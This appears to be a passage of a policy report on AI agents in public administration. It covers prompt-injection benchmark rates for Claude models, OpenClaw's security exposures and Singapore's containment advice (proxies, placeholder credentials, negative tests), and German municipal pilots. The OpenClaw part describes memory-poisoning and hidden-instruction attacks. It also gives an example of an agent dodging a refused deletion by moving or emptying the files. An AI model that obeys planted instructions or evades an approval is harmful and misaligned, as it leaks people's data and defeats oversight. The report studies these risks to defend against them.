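Newer models do much better. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, includes a benchmark built by Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest. It contains 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. Against Claude Fable 5.1, attackers succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time with a single attempt and 1.0 per cent of the time with fifteen. Among other developers' models, the lowest success rate at fifteen attempts was 9.2 per cent, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24 and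 53 per cent. An authority's choice of model therefore greatly affects how often such attacks succeed.

The way an agent reaches its tools also affects how often attacks succeed. Most of the successful attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 in this benchmark occurred when it operated a screen, where the success rate at fifteen attempts was 4.1 per cent. The rate was 0.3 per cent for coding and zero for agents that called tools directly. This is one more reason for a public office to prefer a programming interface where it has the choice.

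Anthropic also tested the model in computer-use, coding and browser tasks, counting an attack as successful if the agent followed the injected instruction. In the computer-use and coding tests, an automated attacker had trained on the same scenarios it was later scored on. In the browser test, people had developed the attacks against an older model. The safeguards included a program that inspects incoming content for injected instructions and, in the browser test, another that blocks dangerous actions.

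| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Success per attempt, no added safeguards | Success per attempt, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1,804 known attacks, 37 scenarios | 0.1% | Not tested |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% (2 scenarios breached) | 0.07% (2 breached) |
| Browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% (10 breached) | 0% |
| Coding, strongest attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% (38 breached) | 12.80% (36 breached) |

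The coding result looks alarming beside the others because of attacks that went through an older model. Anthropic's filters pass requests to that model when they flag a dangerous subject such as hacking. All the successful attacks in the coding test took this route, and none of the 2,826 requests that Claude Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks also came after the session had switched models. An authority may therefore evaluate one model but use another for some requests.

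Results also change with the test. The Decoder reported that 2.0 per cent of attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8 per cent for the same model, after the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5 per cent in the contest, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single "very strong" attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. A supplier that quotes a percentage in a bid should therefore name the test, the number of attempts and the safeguards.

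### What repeated attempts add up to

A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.5 per cent, the lowest rate in the contest, an attacker has about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and is almost certain to succeed within 1,000. At 0.07 per cent, the rate in the newer computer-use test, the chance over 1,000 attempts is still about one in two.

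Independence means that the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next, but in practice it often does. A well-protected scenario may resist every attack, so failed attacks cluster there and the formula overstates the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. Published results make it possible to check how far off the formula is. The table uses The Decoder's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and those VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a screen without safeguards.

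| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula is roughly right for ten or fifteen attempts but greatly overstates the risk for a hundred. By then, the result depends mainly on how many scenarios an attacker can breach at all. Claude Opus 4.6's 78.6 per cent equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's computer-use test in September had 14 scenarios. If the earlier test had the same number, three scenarios probably withstood all 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the figure to 57.1 per cent, or 8 out of 14. Seven months later, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in only two scenarios,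 a big improvement even if the attacks were not identical.

An authority may learn more from the expected number of breaches, which is the same whether or not the sessions are independent. If 2,000 applicants' agents load a page with a hostile advert and the attack works 0.5 per cent of the time, ten applicants are affected on average. Independence affects only how the breaches are distributed. If the sessions are nearly identical, the attack may usually fail in all of them but occasionally succeed in hundreds. Public services are prone to this pattern because the same agent takes everyone through the same form.

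Attacking more victims takes barely any extra effort. Anthropic points out that an email with a hidden instruction can compromise every agent that summarises it, whether the attacker sends it to one inbox or a thousand. Switching models may not help much. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the contest also worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, and variants of a single template succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

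Repeated attempts make an attacker more likely to be detected, but this protects an authority only if someone is monitoring for attacks. Staff would need a record of the suspicious text the agent encountered, including failed attacks, and a way to remove the source before someone improves the attack.

### Who should guard against what

The Cyber Security Agency calls security a shared responsibility and divides safeguards among the supplier of the platform or model, the organisation that deploys the agent, and the end user. Each safeguard should go to whoever is best placed to anticipate and manage the risk. The principle is sensible, but its effect depends on how much responsibility falls to the user.

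The supplier can train the model to resist injected instructions, run programs that inspect incoming text and pay people to attack the system. It also sees attacks on many customers, not just one agency. But it does not know that a particular housing form should never contain a diagnosis. Its best results may also depend on safeguards in its own product. The zero result in Anthropic's browser test was for Claude Cowork, one of the company's own applications, with its strongest safeguards on. An authority that builds its own agent on the same model has to check which of those safeguards it gets.

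The deploying organisation should carry the largest share. It can restrict the agent to a list of approved websites, which could have stopped the stray visits in the sandbox whether or not the model recognised an attack. It can also block adverts, limit the documents it passes to the agent, and set how long it keeps screenshots. It decides how to isolate the agent and which credentials to give it. Dziemian and colleagues similarly conclude that training models to resist attacks is not enough and that the design of the system should limit what an agent can do. A list of approved websites does not protect against hostile text on an approved site, and it needs upkeep when information about assistance comes from several programmes.

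The citizen knows things that the supplier and the office don't, so she can spot a wrong income or an unnecessary diagnosis if the form shows them clearly before submission. If she is watching the browser, she may notice that it has moved to an unfamiliar address, although a good imitation of a government site would fool many people. She can't see text hidden in a page's code, a background request that sends her data elsewhere, or the server where her screenshots are stored.

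The agent's own report won't help the applicant much because, as Gray Swan points out, the user sees an ordinary response and has no idea that anything happened. Many interfaces also log the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Terms of use that require applicants to check the agent's work would therefore give them a duty they lack the means to fulfil. This would be especially unfair to people who turned to the agent because they were ill or struggled with official language.

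An office can realistically ask applicants to read a short list of the facts on the form and report anything that looks wrong. The office, which knows the genuine addresses, is better placed to decide in advance on questions such as whether the agent may open a certain website. It should also bear the loss from an attack that the applicant could not have noticed. If a hidden instruction changes the bank account on her claim, she should get her money without having to prove first how it happened.

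## OpenClaw: what a widely used agent exposes and how Singapore advises containing it

OpenClaw does whatever its owner asks, usually on the owner's computer, whereas the agent in Google's sandbox worked on tasks that officials had chosen. OpenClaw is open-source software that connects a language model to the owner's files and applications. People instruct it through chat services such as WhatsApp or Slack, and it can draft emails, coordinate schedules, answer customers or run code. Peter Steinberger started it as a hobby project and released it in November 2025, and Krebs on Security (2026) reported rapid adoption in the months that followed.

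According to People Matters, Chinese authorities told government agencies and state-owned enterprises in March 2026 to avoid installing OpenClaw. But Singapore published advice on how to use it more safely. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), dated 14 May, draws on the experience of GovTech, the Cyber Security Agency (CSA) and companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Despite its title, it does not follow a particular deployment or measure how well the recommended controls work. Two weeks later, CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) condensed the advice into one list for individuals and a stricter one for organisations.

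### How each exposure works

Suppose a clerk in a city's events office installs OpenClaw on her work laptop to help with street festival permits. By default, the agent inherits the privileges of the account that installed it. If she can open the permit files, the shared drive and her payslips, so can the agent. OpenClaw also stores keys and login tokens on the same machine, so an attacker who takes over the agent can use every account it uses. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains that in versions before 2026.1.29, an attacker could exploit one flaw just by getting the user to click a malicious link.

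The clerk then adds the agent to her team's Slack channel. IMDA found that OpenClaw often trusts any message from a connected channel and has no fine-grained permissions for individual users. A contractor in the channel could therefore ask the agent for a file that only the clerk is allowed to open. According to OpenClaw's documentation, everyone who can message an agent shares its permissions. Separate chat histories protect privacy but do not divide those permissions. Steinberger writes on OpenClaw's blog that this is by design, because the software is built for one trusted person per agent. That is reasonable for a laptop at home, but an office would need a separate agent and credentials for each group with different access rights.

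Data also leaves the laptop when OpenClaw works as intended. OpenClaw usually relies on an outside model, such as Claude or GPT, to decide what to do next, and it sends that model the user's messages, along with files or emails as context. If the clerk asks for a summary of a resident's complaint, she may not realise that her request sends the complaint to another company.

Add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills, bring in other people's instructions and code. Anyone can upload one to ClawHub, the public marketplace. IMDA cites a report by the security firm Trend Micro that criminals had disguised Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple computers, as video downloaders and Google Workspace tools. The clerk may not choose the skill herself, because the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, according to *VeriGrey* (2026), lets an agent find and install others on its own.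 Existing scanners examine each skill separately, so they cannot show how an agent will behave once it has several.

OpenClaw also keeps a long-term memory of its owner's preferences and past work, which lets an attacker plant instructions for later use. In IMDA's example, one message tells the agent to gather all relevant data in one place when it prepares a financial report. Another tells it to copy any such collection to an outside backup. Both look like routine office practices, so the agent stores them. When somebody asks for a financial report weeks later, the agent gathers the data and copies it to the outside backup. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* treats memory as a fourth danger alongside Willison's three (private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out). Restarting the agent does not help, because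 it reads the same memory again.

Experiments also give some support for treating memory as a weak point. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) ran 205 test cases with each of two models. With both models, OpenClaw's defenses were poor when it took in content and when it updated its stored state.

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) makes an argument similar to Willison's, but also includes autonomous action and extensions in the dangerous combination.

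### The counts, and what has changed since

IMDA took its vulnerability counts from OpenCVE, a service that tracks publicly listed flaws, and its counts of malicious skills from scans by Koi Security. The table also includes Steinberger's figures and the results of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, which ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises.

| Date in 2026 | Count | Source |
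|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 341 malicious skills on ClawHub | IMDA |
| 16 February | 824 malicious skills on ClawHub | IMDA |
| Late April | Over 400 listed vulnerabilities, including over 100 high and over 10 critical | IMDA |
| 30 April | 1,309 reports since 10 January, of which developers published 535 (14 critical) and rejected 746 | OpenClaw |
| September | 24 vulnerabilities confirmed by one audit: 2 high, 16 medium and 6 low | ClawBeat |

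These counts are a poor measure of the danger. OpenClaw's popularity attracts people who look for flaws, and many of their reports are worthless. The developers rejected 95 of the 109 reports submitted as critical. The counts also leave out a large part of the risk, because the developers usually close a report of prompt injection unless the attack also breaks through a boundary such as a login check or a sandbox. For example, the counts exclude an attack in which a hidden line in an email makes the agent misuse a tool it is allowed to use.

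The figures for malicious skills have a similar problem. The count more than doubled in fifteen days, but some of the increase may reflect more thorough searching. Scanners also flag harmless skills. Steinberger reported that the team closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub in a month, around 460 of which were appeals from authors whose work the automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious. Malicious skills continued to be a problem after February. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more of them, including two that stole data from Macs.

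OpenClaw has changed a great deal since IMDA's study. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) describes the 30 August release as the largest in the project's history. According to TechSpot, the release keeps requested credentials out of the chat history and shows where an add-on comes from before installation. By October, OpenClaw's *Security* described tighter chat defaults. Most channels now send a pairing code to unknown people who message the agent directly, and only listed groups can use the agent, but a listed colleague can still use everything the agent is allowed to do.

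OpenClaw can run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the computer, but OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that this is still off unless the owner turns it on. OpenClaw also runs commands without asking anyone for approval.

Steinberger argues that openness quickly made OpenClaw safer, because outsiders could find and help repair flaws. *ASTELD* (2026) reviews assessments by five security organisations and concludes that OpenClaw's problems are structural. Both views have some support. The audit found no critical flaws, and the developers repaired everything that needed action. But on 26 September, five days after ClawBeat's summary, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed another high-severity flaw, a missing authorisation check in the Slack connection. Patches can remove individual flaws, but an agent with its owner's full access will still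 be dangerous when it makes a mistake.

Frequent patches also create work. Before version 2.0, the project shipped 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days. An authority that took a month to test each update would have been around fourteen releases behind. The audit's fixes also went into a long-term support version, which should suit a public office better.

### Containing the agent

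IMDA suggests using several agents with narrow roles, such as one for scheduling and another for coding, and advises against a single all-powerful agent. In the events office, one agent could read applications while another kept the calendar. A malicious instruction in an application would then reach an agent that cannot change a booking. This works only if the agents have separate accounts and the calendar agent does not treat the reading agent's output as instructions.

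The agents should also run on a dedicated device or cloud machine rather than on the clerk's laptop. *ASTELD* reports that Microsoft considers the minimum precaution to be a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with non-privileged credentials. A container, a lighter way of separating programs, shares the operating system's core with the rest of the machine, and IMDA warns that an attacker may be able to escape from one.

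Isolating the machine that runs an agent protects the rest of the office, but not what is inside that machine. According to OpenClaw's documentation, if the agent, its credentials and its command line are all in one process, putting that process in a virtual machine does not separate them. The developers therefore recommend keeping credentials and rules in a trusted part, called the gateway, and running commands elsewhere.

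IMDA wants the same separation for safeguards, with the stop switch, the limits on outgoing traffic and the logging running in a layer that the agent cannot reach or change. Otherwise, even without an attacker, the agent might disable one by accident, for example by deleting its log while freeing up disk space. By default, OpenClaw writes its log to a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart, so IMDA advises saving it somewhere permanent.

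Outgoing requests should pass through a proxy, an intermediary that decides which services the agent may contact. A firewall can also restrict the agent to a list of permitted addresses, but a proxy can inspect, alter and log each request and limit how many the agent makes. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's more restricted version of OpenClaw, intercepts requests to unlisted addresses and prompts the operator to approve them. Its default list in April 2026 included GitHub and Telegram, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). An agent could leak a permit file through either service, so an office that does not need them should remove them from the list.

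Finally, IMDA recommends pre-approval for actions such as payments, deleting critical data or sending messages on the organisation's behalf. Where possible, software should enforce this requirement, because during a long task the model can overlook a written instruction to ask first. If the email system holds each message until the clerk releases it, no message goes out unapproved, even if the model overlooks the instruction.

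The approval also has to cover exactly what will happen, or the agent could rewrite a script after the clerk approves it and run the new version. OpenClaw's approval system, when the owner turns it on, ties each approval to the exact request and, where possible, to one specific file. It refuses a script command if it cannot identify the file the command will run. Trail of Bits found that this kind of gap can be hard to close, because in several places OpenClaw checked one thing and later acted on another. Version 2.0 also cancels a one-time approval if an automated task changes its behaviour.

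### One request with a placeholder credential

IMDA recommends a method in which the agent never holds the real credential and so cannot reveal it. The agent sends a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the credential. In this example, the events agent needs to look up permit 4471 in the city's records system. An administrator has put the real credential in a vault, a protected store for secrets.

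1. The agent writes a request for permit 4471 and puts the placeholder where the key belongs.
2. The request goes to the proxy, because the agent's machine has no other route to the network.
3. The proxy checks which agent is calling, whether the records system is on its list, and whether this agent may read permits.
4. The proxy fetches a real token from the vault and swaps it for the placeholder. The token allows reading only and expires within minutes.
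5. The records system checks the token and returns the permit.
6. The proxy logs the request and passes the permit to the agent, without the token.

If a hidden instruction makes the agent post its credentials on a website, the attacker gets only the placeholder, which is useless anywhere else. This works only if the proxy never inserts the real token into a request to an unapproved address. Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, has built a working version. The sandbox holds a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the user's login token only into requests to Docker's own domains.

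Website passwords need a slightly different method. With 1Password's tool for Claude, the agent asks for access, the user approves, and the password manager fills in the login page without showing the agent the password. This would suit a computer-use agent that operates an old system through its on-screen interface.

OpenClaw now has its own proxy for secrets, and the temporary cloud machines it can use for coding receive credentials that expire after ten minutes. But in May, OpenClaw's documentation still described moving credentials out of ordinary files as optional. The agent can read any key left in a file it has access to, so moving only some keys leaves the rest exposed. The proxy is also a valuable target because it has to read the traffic to insert a token, so both credentials and case data pass through it.

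### Testing whether the controls work

A rule in a settings file may have no effect. IMDA gives the example of network isolation that fails because of how a container's networking is set up. It therefore recommends negative tests, in which testers attempt forbidden actions, with pass/fail criteria set before deployment.

A tester could ask the events agent to open a payroll file, contact an unlisted website or change a permit, which it is only allowed to read. Another tester could send it an instruction from a Slack account that is not on the list. Each attempt should fail, and the log should record it.

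The tester also needs to know why an attempt failed. If the model declines to open the payroll file, the file permissions remain untested, and the model may comply with a differently worded request. The tester should therefore also try to open the file from the agent's account without involving the model, and check that the system blocks the attempt.

ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises a blogger's test in which an agent refused to create a file outside its assigned folder but could read, change and delete other files outside it. This was one test with a small model, and OpenClaw's built-in audit had warned that sandboxing was off. Even so, a tester who stopped after the refusal would have wrongly concluded that the agent was confined to its folder.

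Results depend heavily on settings, so testers should record these too. In *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objected that they had disabled guardrails, given the agents broad access and left sandboxing off. That is a fair reason not to treat the results as typical. However, sandboxing is off by default, so an office that doesn't turn it on would share at least that weakness.

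Testers should check separately that the agent asks for approval when it should. In IMDA's example, someone asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder". The agent should show which files it plans to delete and wait for approval. Testers should also place the deletion near the end of a long task, when the model is more likely to have lost track of an instruction to ask first.

Then the tester should refuse the request to delete the files. The agent should either continue with work that does not depend on the deletion or report that it could not finish. It should not move the files, empty them or ask again every minute. Moving or emptying the files may technically obey the rule against deleting, so the tester has to check the state of the folder as well as the approval log. The tester can also leave one request unanswered to check that the agent does not treat silence as consent, which it should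 never do.

An office should repeat the main tests after each update and whenever it adds a skill. Between tests, OpenClaw's built-in audit can flag risky settings, but it mostly checks configuration. If an agent fails in real use, CSA advises rebuilding it from a clean copy and including its memory and any connected services in the recovery, since a rebuilt agent that reloads poisoned memory will repeat the failure.

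### What the controls cannot prevent, and what they cost

Even when all of these controls work, an agent can still misuse access it is supposed to have. An events agent with permission to read permits can read the wrong one, and the proxy will still supply a valid token. If the agent is allowed to email organisers, it can include one organiser's phone number in an email to another. The proxy could limit the number of requests or scan for phone numbers, but it cannot easily determine whether a number belongs in a given email.

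A person might catch the error before approving the email, if she has time to read it properly. The controls also do not keep data from the outside model, because the proxy has to let the agent contact that model.

The restrictions also remove much of what makes OpenClaw attractive. In Rudolph's example, a man's brother texts to ask which iPad the man bought for their father. The man tells the agent to find the answer, and it searches his email for the receipt and replies. This requires access to his private inbox and to a message from someone else, and the ability to send a reply. If separate agents handled email and messages, he would probably have to copy the answer from one to the other himself.

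OpenClaw's strict starting configuration goes further and blocks file access, commands and automated tasks until the owner allows them again. Steinberger acknowledges that security changes take some features away from ordinary users, mostly to guard against threats that people working alone never face. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), says that greater access makes these agents more interesting and more dangerous.

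IMDA accepts this trade-off but wants people to make it deliberately, not by overlooking a default setting. It advises against using the open-source version in systems that handle sensitive data, which rules it out for most benefits work and for many permits. Lin (2026) acknowledges in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that most organisations' IT departments ban such agents by default. Lin's project adds firmer boundaries and central control, but in September its developers still considered it suitable only for internal pilots.

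A public office could start with work that needs little access. An agent on a separate machine, with no personal files and no permission to send anything, could collect road closures from websites each morning and draft a list for the events team. A clerk would still have to check the list and copy it into the calendar, so the office would save less time than with an agent that did everything. But if the agent followed a hostile instruction on one of the websites, the likely result would be a bad list.

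## Germany's Agentic AI Hub: twenty pilots in municipal offices

From March to May 2026, German municipalities tried out AI products from nine start-ups in 20 pilots, on tasks ranging from meeting minutes to applications for care assistance. The Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation (BMDS) set up the programme, called the Agentic AI Hub, and reported the results in *Deutschland kann KI* ("Germany can do AI"). The report is promotional in tone, but it contains far more figures than the published accounts of Singapore's sandbox. By the end, 14 of the 20 pilots were in daily use, and the other six ran in isolated test environments.

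### Selection, money and responsibility

BMDS commissioned DigitalService, a software company owned by the federal government, to run the pilots. According to DigitalService's *Agentic AI Hub*, about 400 start-ups and almost 200 municipalities applied within two weeks. The organisers chose projects for strategic fit, representativeness and potential to scale. They also favoured municipalities and start-ups that already worked together informally, because they could start sooner. That makes sense for a three-month trial, but a town that already knows its supplier will probably find a pilot easier than most of Germany's roughly 11,000 municipalities would.

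The sources differ on the programme's size. BMDS counts 19 municipalities but lists only 18 places, even with two Berlin districts counted separately. An entry in the OECD's policy database, *Agentic AI Hub* (2026), dates the launch to 9 March and gives 17 municipalities, ten start-ups and 18 pilots.

The budget was small. According to the Bundestag's *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the government told parliament that it had agreed on at most €500,000 for material costs, including €212,849 for the pilots. The €212,849 works out to about €10,600 per pilot.

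To avoid a long procurement process, the Hub used a short contract called a Mission Agreement. Each municipality was the operator of its product and had formal final responsibility for how it used data. A rural district could therefore be responsible for software that a start-up had built and a federal ministry had selected, even if the district had no one who could examine it.

BMDS based its evaluation on repeated standardised questionnaires, expert interviews and the participants' own reports, with a cut-off date of 28 May. It names no outside evaluator. Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the outcome, since the start-ups hoped for contracts and the municipalities had competed for a place. In the survey, 95 per cent of municipalities were highly satisfied, and more than half hired their start-up afterwards. The contracts are better evidence than the questionnaires because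 municipalities paid for them, but neither shows how often the software was wrong.

### Three levels of autonomy

BMDS sorts the products by how independently they can work. The table adds the number of pilots for each.

| Level | What the software can do | Products and number of pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reactive assistants | Turn an input, such as a recording, into an output, such as minutes | Speechmind (1), Tucan.ai (1) |
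| 2. Guided agents | Plan and carry out intermediate steps with tools, within fixed limits | forml (2), LeistungsLotse (1), Myo (4), summ ai (7) |
| 3. Highly autonomous systems | Read and write through tools independently, pursue broader goals and work around errors | Celonis (2), Deepset (1), Lector.ai (1) |

Speechmind and Tucan.ai transcribe and summarise meetings. They do not choose actions or call tools to reach a goal, so they are not agents in the strict sense. The seven summ ai pilots are a borderline case. The software turns a spoken or written description of an office procedure into a standardised diagram. It needed no connection to other systems and handled no sensitive data about citizens, so a mistake would only have produced a wrong diagram. Nine of the 20 pilots therefore provide little evidence about supervising an agent that works on people's cases.

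The levels also describe what a product can do, which may be more than it did in the pilot. Celonis is at the highest level, but in Munich it worked on a first version of a tool that summarises naturalisation case files, and in Nuremberg it produced a dashboard for debt collection. Only Lector.ai and Deepset tested a highly autonomous system on incoming documents, each in one district.

An agent that works around errors is convenient but hard to supervise. For example, if it cannot read an applicant's latest bank statement, it might complete the task using the previous month's, and the caseworker would need to know. BMDS presents self-correction as a strength and does not explain how staff would find out when it happens.

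No AI system in any of the pilots decided a case or issued an official notice. A caseworker carried out the professional check, made the final decision and gave the approval. This pre-approval covers the decision but not the steps that lead to it. By the time the caseworker opens a file, software may have split a scanned bundle into separate documents, labelled them, extracted the income and listed what is missing. If it has mislabelled a pension statement, then before anyone decides the case, the office may ask the applicant for a document she has already sent.

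### Lector.ai and requests for personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an authority what data it holds about them. In the Neckar-Odenwald district, answering such a request took two to four weeks. Staff spent four to eight hours coordinating with other departments, and the request waited internally for five to 15 days.

Lector.ai's platform processes incoming documents from the time the post arrives until they are handed over to the next system. It uses models that read both text and images, and the office can configure where a person has to step in. BMDS reports that turnaround fell by more than 90 per cent, to between a few hours and one day. Coordination took 30 to 60 minutes and internal waiting only minutes. The office saved up to 28 hours where a request involved extensive copies.

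It is plausible that the pilots saved time, since much of the original time was waiting and even simple software can remove a queue. But BMDS does not say how many requests there were or where the earlier figures came from. Round ranges such as "two to four weeks" look more like staff estimates than averages from a case log. The 28-hour figure is a maximum, so it does not show how long an ordinary request takes.

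An answer also has to be complete and contain only the right person's data. If the agent overlooks a file, the resident is unlikely to notice, because she does not know what the district holds. If it includes a page about her neighbour, the district has leaked personal data. BMDS gives no figures for either error. Staff could have measured both by also answering a sample of requests without the agent and comparing the results.

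### Myo and applications for care assistance

Myo's tool, formfix, helps people apply for *Hilfe zur Pflege*, a means-tested benefit for those who cannot afford the care they need. Incomplete applications cause long exchanges of letters. The tool guides the applicant through the form step by step and arranges the documents in the order the caseworker needs. The start-up stresses that the tool does not decide on entitlement or automatically approve or reject anything. Cologne, the district of Heinsberg and two Berlin boroughs took part.

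According to BMDS, work on the documents fell by 31 per cent, from 260 to 180 minutes per application, and total turnaround fell by 45 per cent, from 85 to 47 days. On a five-point scale, the tool's average rating was 4.77 from citizens, 4.66 from the offices and 4.00 from care homes. BMDS does not state how many applications or ratings these averages include.

The turnaround figure may be too low because the pilot was short, a problem the report does not discuss. Only 80 days passed between the launch on 9 March and the cut-off on 28 May, so an application that took the old average of 85 days could not have been finished in time. If BMDS averaged only the applications that offices completed during the pilot, it left out the slow ones. For example, if half of all applications take 45 days and half take 125, the average is 85. Only the quick half would be complete at the cut-off, so the average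 would seem to have fallen to 45 days although nothing had changed.

The result also depends on when offices start counting processing time. If they used to count from the arrival of an incomplete application and now count from the submission of a complete one, part of the wait has moved to before the count begins, while the applicant is still completing the application. BMDS does not define the starting point. These problems affect the saving in working time less, though simple cases, which finish early, probably also need less work.

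BMDS adds that the improvement was the same at every site, from 260 to 180 minutes and from 85 to 47 days. Four separate measurements are unlikely to have given identical results, especially as some offices exchanged documents online while others had to use PDFs and the post. The figures are more likely a pooled average.

A guided form that prevents missing documents should still save time, and the offices evidently liked it. But other cities should not use the 45 per cent figure in their budget plans until somebody has followed a group of applications, including the slow ones, from arrival to decision.

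### LeistungsLotse and the two-person check

The town of Nettetal tested LeistungsLotse for housing benefit. The product combines an online application service with a specialist administrative system, which is software an authority uses to handle one type of case. It is meant to keep the whole process digital and to serve as a basis for AI agents.

The published figures cover use of the website. Of 180 visitors, 137 used its functions, 54 completed registration and 18 submitted a fully digital application, which is 10 per cent of visitors and a third of those who registered. BMDS does not distinguish between visitors who may only have been curious and those who may have given up at a difficult question.

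LeistungsLotse combines fixed rules with a language model. This suits housing benefit because ordinary software can calculate the amount from household size, rent and income, and the model is useful mainly for reading documents. The model can still extract the wrong income, which would make the calculation wrong. LeistungsLotse therefore requires a two-person check (the "four-eyes principle"), and a human caseworker decides whether to grant the benefit.

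A second reviewer helps only if they can catch errors the first one missed. If each reviewer independently catches 80 per cent of errors, together they catch 96 per cent. But the second check adds very little if both read the same summary and neither opens the payslip. BMDS does not describe what the two reviewers see, or whether the second knows the first one's conclusion.

Eighteen applications are also too few to test whether the check catches serious errors. Even if one in twenty contained such an error, a batch of 18 would have none about 40 per cent of the time. The pilot shows that Nettetal could run the procedure at low volume, but not whether two people would still read carefully with hundreds of applications waiting.

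### Measured, simulated and missing results

Deepset's pilot in the district of Borken gives the most useful account of quality. The software sorted the documents in care applications and extracted financial data for checking applicants' assets. It was 76.7 per cent accurate at separating, naming and classifying documents and 60 per cent accurate at the asset check, against a target of more than 90 per cent. Total processing time still fell by 20 per cent, and the time taken by the automated steps fell by 35 per cent.

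Because 40 per cent of the results are wrong, a caseworker cannot safely leave any of them unchecked. If she checks them all, the software may still save her time by finding the right page.

The system cost about one US dollar to run on a 75-page application. It processed 1.3 million tokens, or over 17,000 per page, which is many times what a page of text contains. It must have gone over much of the material repeatedly or processed it as images.

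| Pilot | Reported result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lector.ai | Data requests: from 2–4 weeks to at most a day | Reported before-and-after ranges, number of requests not given |
| Myo | Work: from 260 to 180 minutes; turnaround: from 85 to 47 days | Reported averages, number of applications not given |
| LeistungsLotse | 18 digital applications from 180 visitors | Count of website use |
| Deepset | 20% less processing time; 76.7% and 60% accuracy | Pilot results, sample size not given |
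| Tucan.ai | Editing of minutes: from about 45 to about 10 minutes | Reported before-and-after estimate |
| Speechmind | 83 of 90 available recording hours used | Count of use |
| summ ai | €13,711 in Metzingen, €11,000 in Rostock | Simulated savings |
| Celonis, Munich | Savings and fewer lawsuits over delays | Simulated |
| Celonis, Nuremberg | Dashboard for debt collection | No savings figure |
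| forml | Working prototype for housing permits | Synthetic data, no effect measured |

The savings are simulated rather than realised, and they depend on assumptions about how staff would work after a change and what their time is worth. The number of diagrams produced with summ ai ranged from 264 in Flensburg to eight in the district of Elbe-Elster. BMDS attributes this to differences in local support and organisation, which seems fair since the product was the same.

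BMDS also reports that 80 per cent of the pilots (16 of 20) processed real municipal data. Since forml used synthetic data and only eleven pilots remain once summ ai is left out, at least five of the 16 must be summ ai pilots. The summ ai pilots handled no sensitive data about citizens.

### Missing interfaces and manual exports

The Hub's clearest finding is that German municipalities use many specialist administrative systems, often without an open programming interface, so a new product cannot read a case or write a result directly. The pilots got around this with PDF exports, scripts and exchange folders. Typically, someone exports a file from the specialist system to a folder the AI product can read, and someone later transfers the result back.

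BMDS classifies 55 per cent of the pilots as end-to-end processes that needed such workarounds, and 45 per cent as isolated islands. It says in its overview that the islands need no connection to other systems, but in a later chapter it attributes their isolation to missing interfaces. The overview is probably right, because the seven summ ai pilots and the two transcription pilots make up nine of the 20, or 45 per cent. That leaves eleven pilots where missing interfaces mattered.

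The problem was worse in some cities than in others. In Nuremberg, the local IT team connected Celonis to the city's system within days, but the data protection and security reviews took longer. Munich had technical trouble connecting the same product. Frankfurt had no electronic case files for its housing permits, whereas Düsseldorf did, so the two cities used forml for different parts of the work.

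Manual transfer slows the work, but it also provides an unintended safeguard. Because a person has to enter each result in the specialist system, an agent cannot change a hundred records there by mistake. An office that builds the missing interface removes this safeguard and needs to replace it, such as by having the interface store the agent's entries as drafts until a caseworker releases them.

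The workarounds mostly weaken security. An exported PDF is a copy of a case file outside the system that controls who may open it and when it must be deleted. If nobody clears the exchange folder, it becomes a second archive with weaker protection. The agent's log also ends at the folder, so an investigator may not be able to tell whether the agent misread an income figure or a clerk copied it wrongly.

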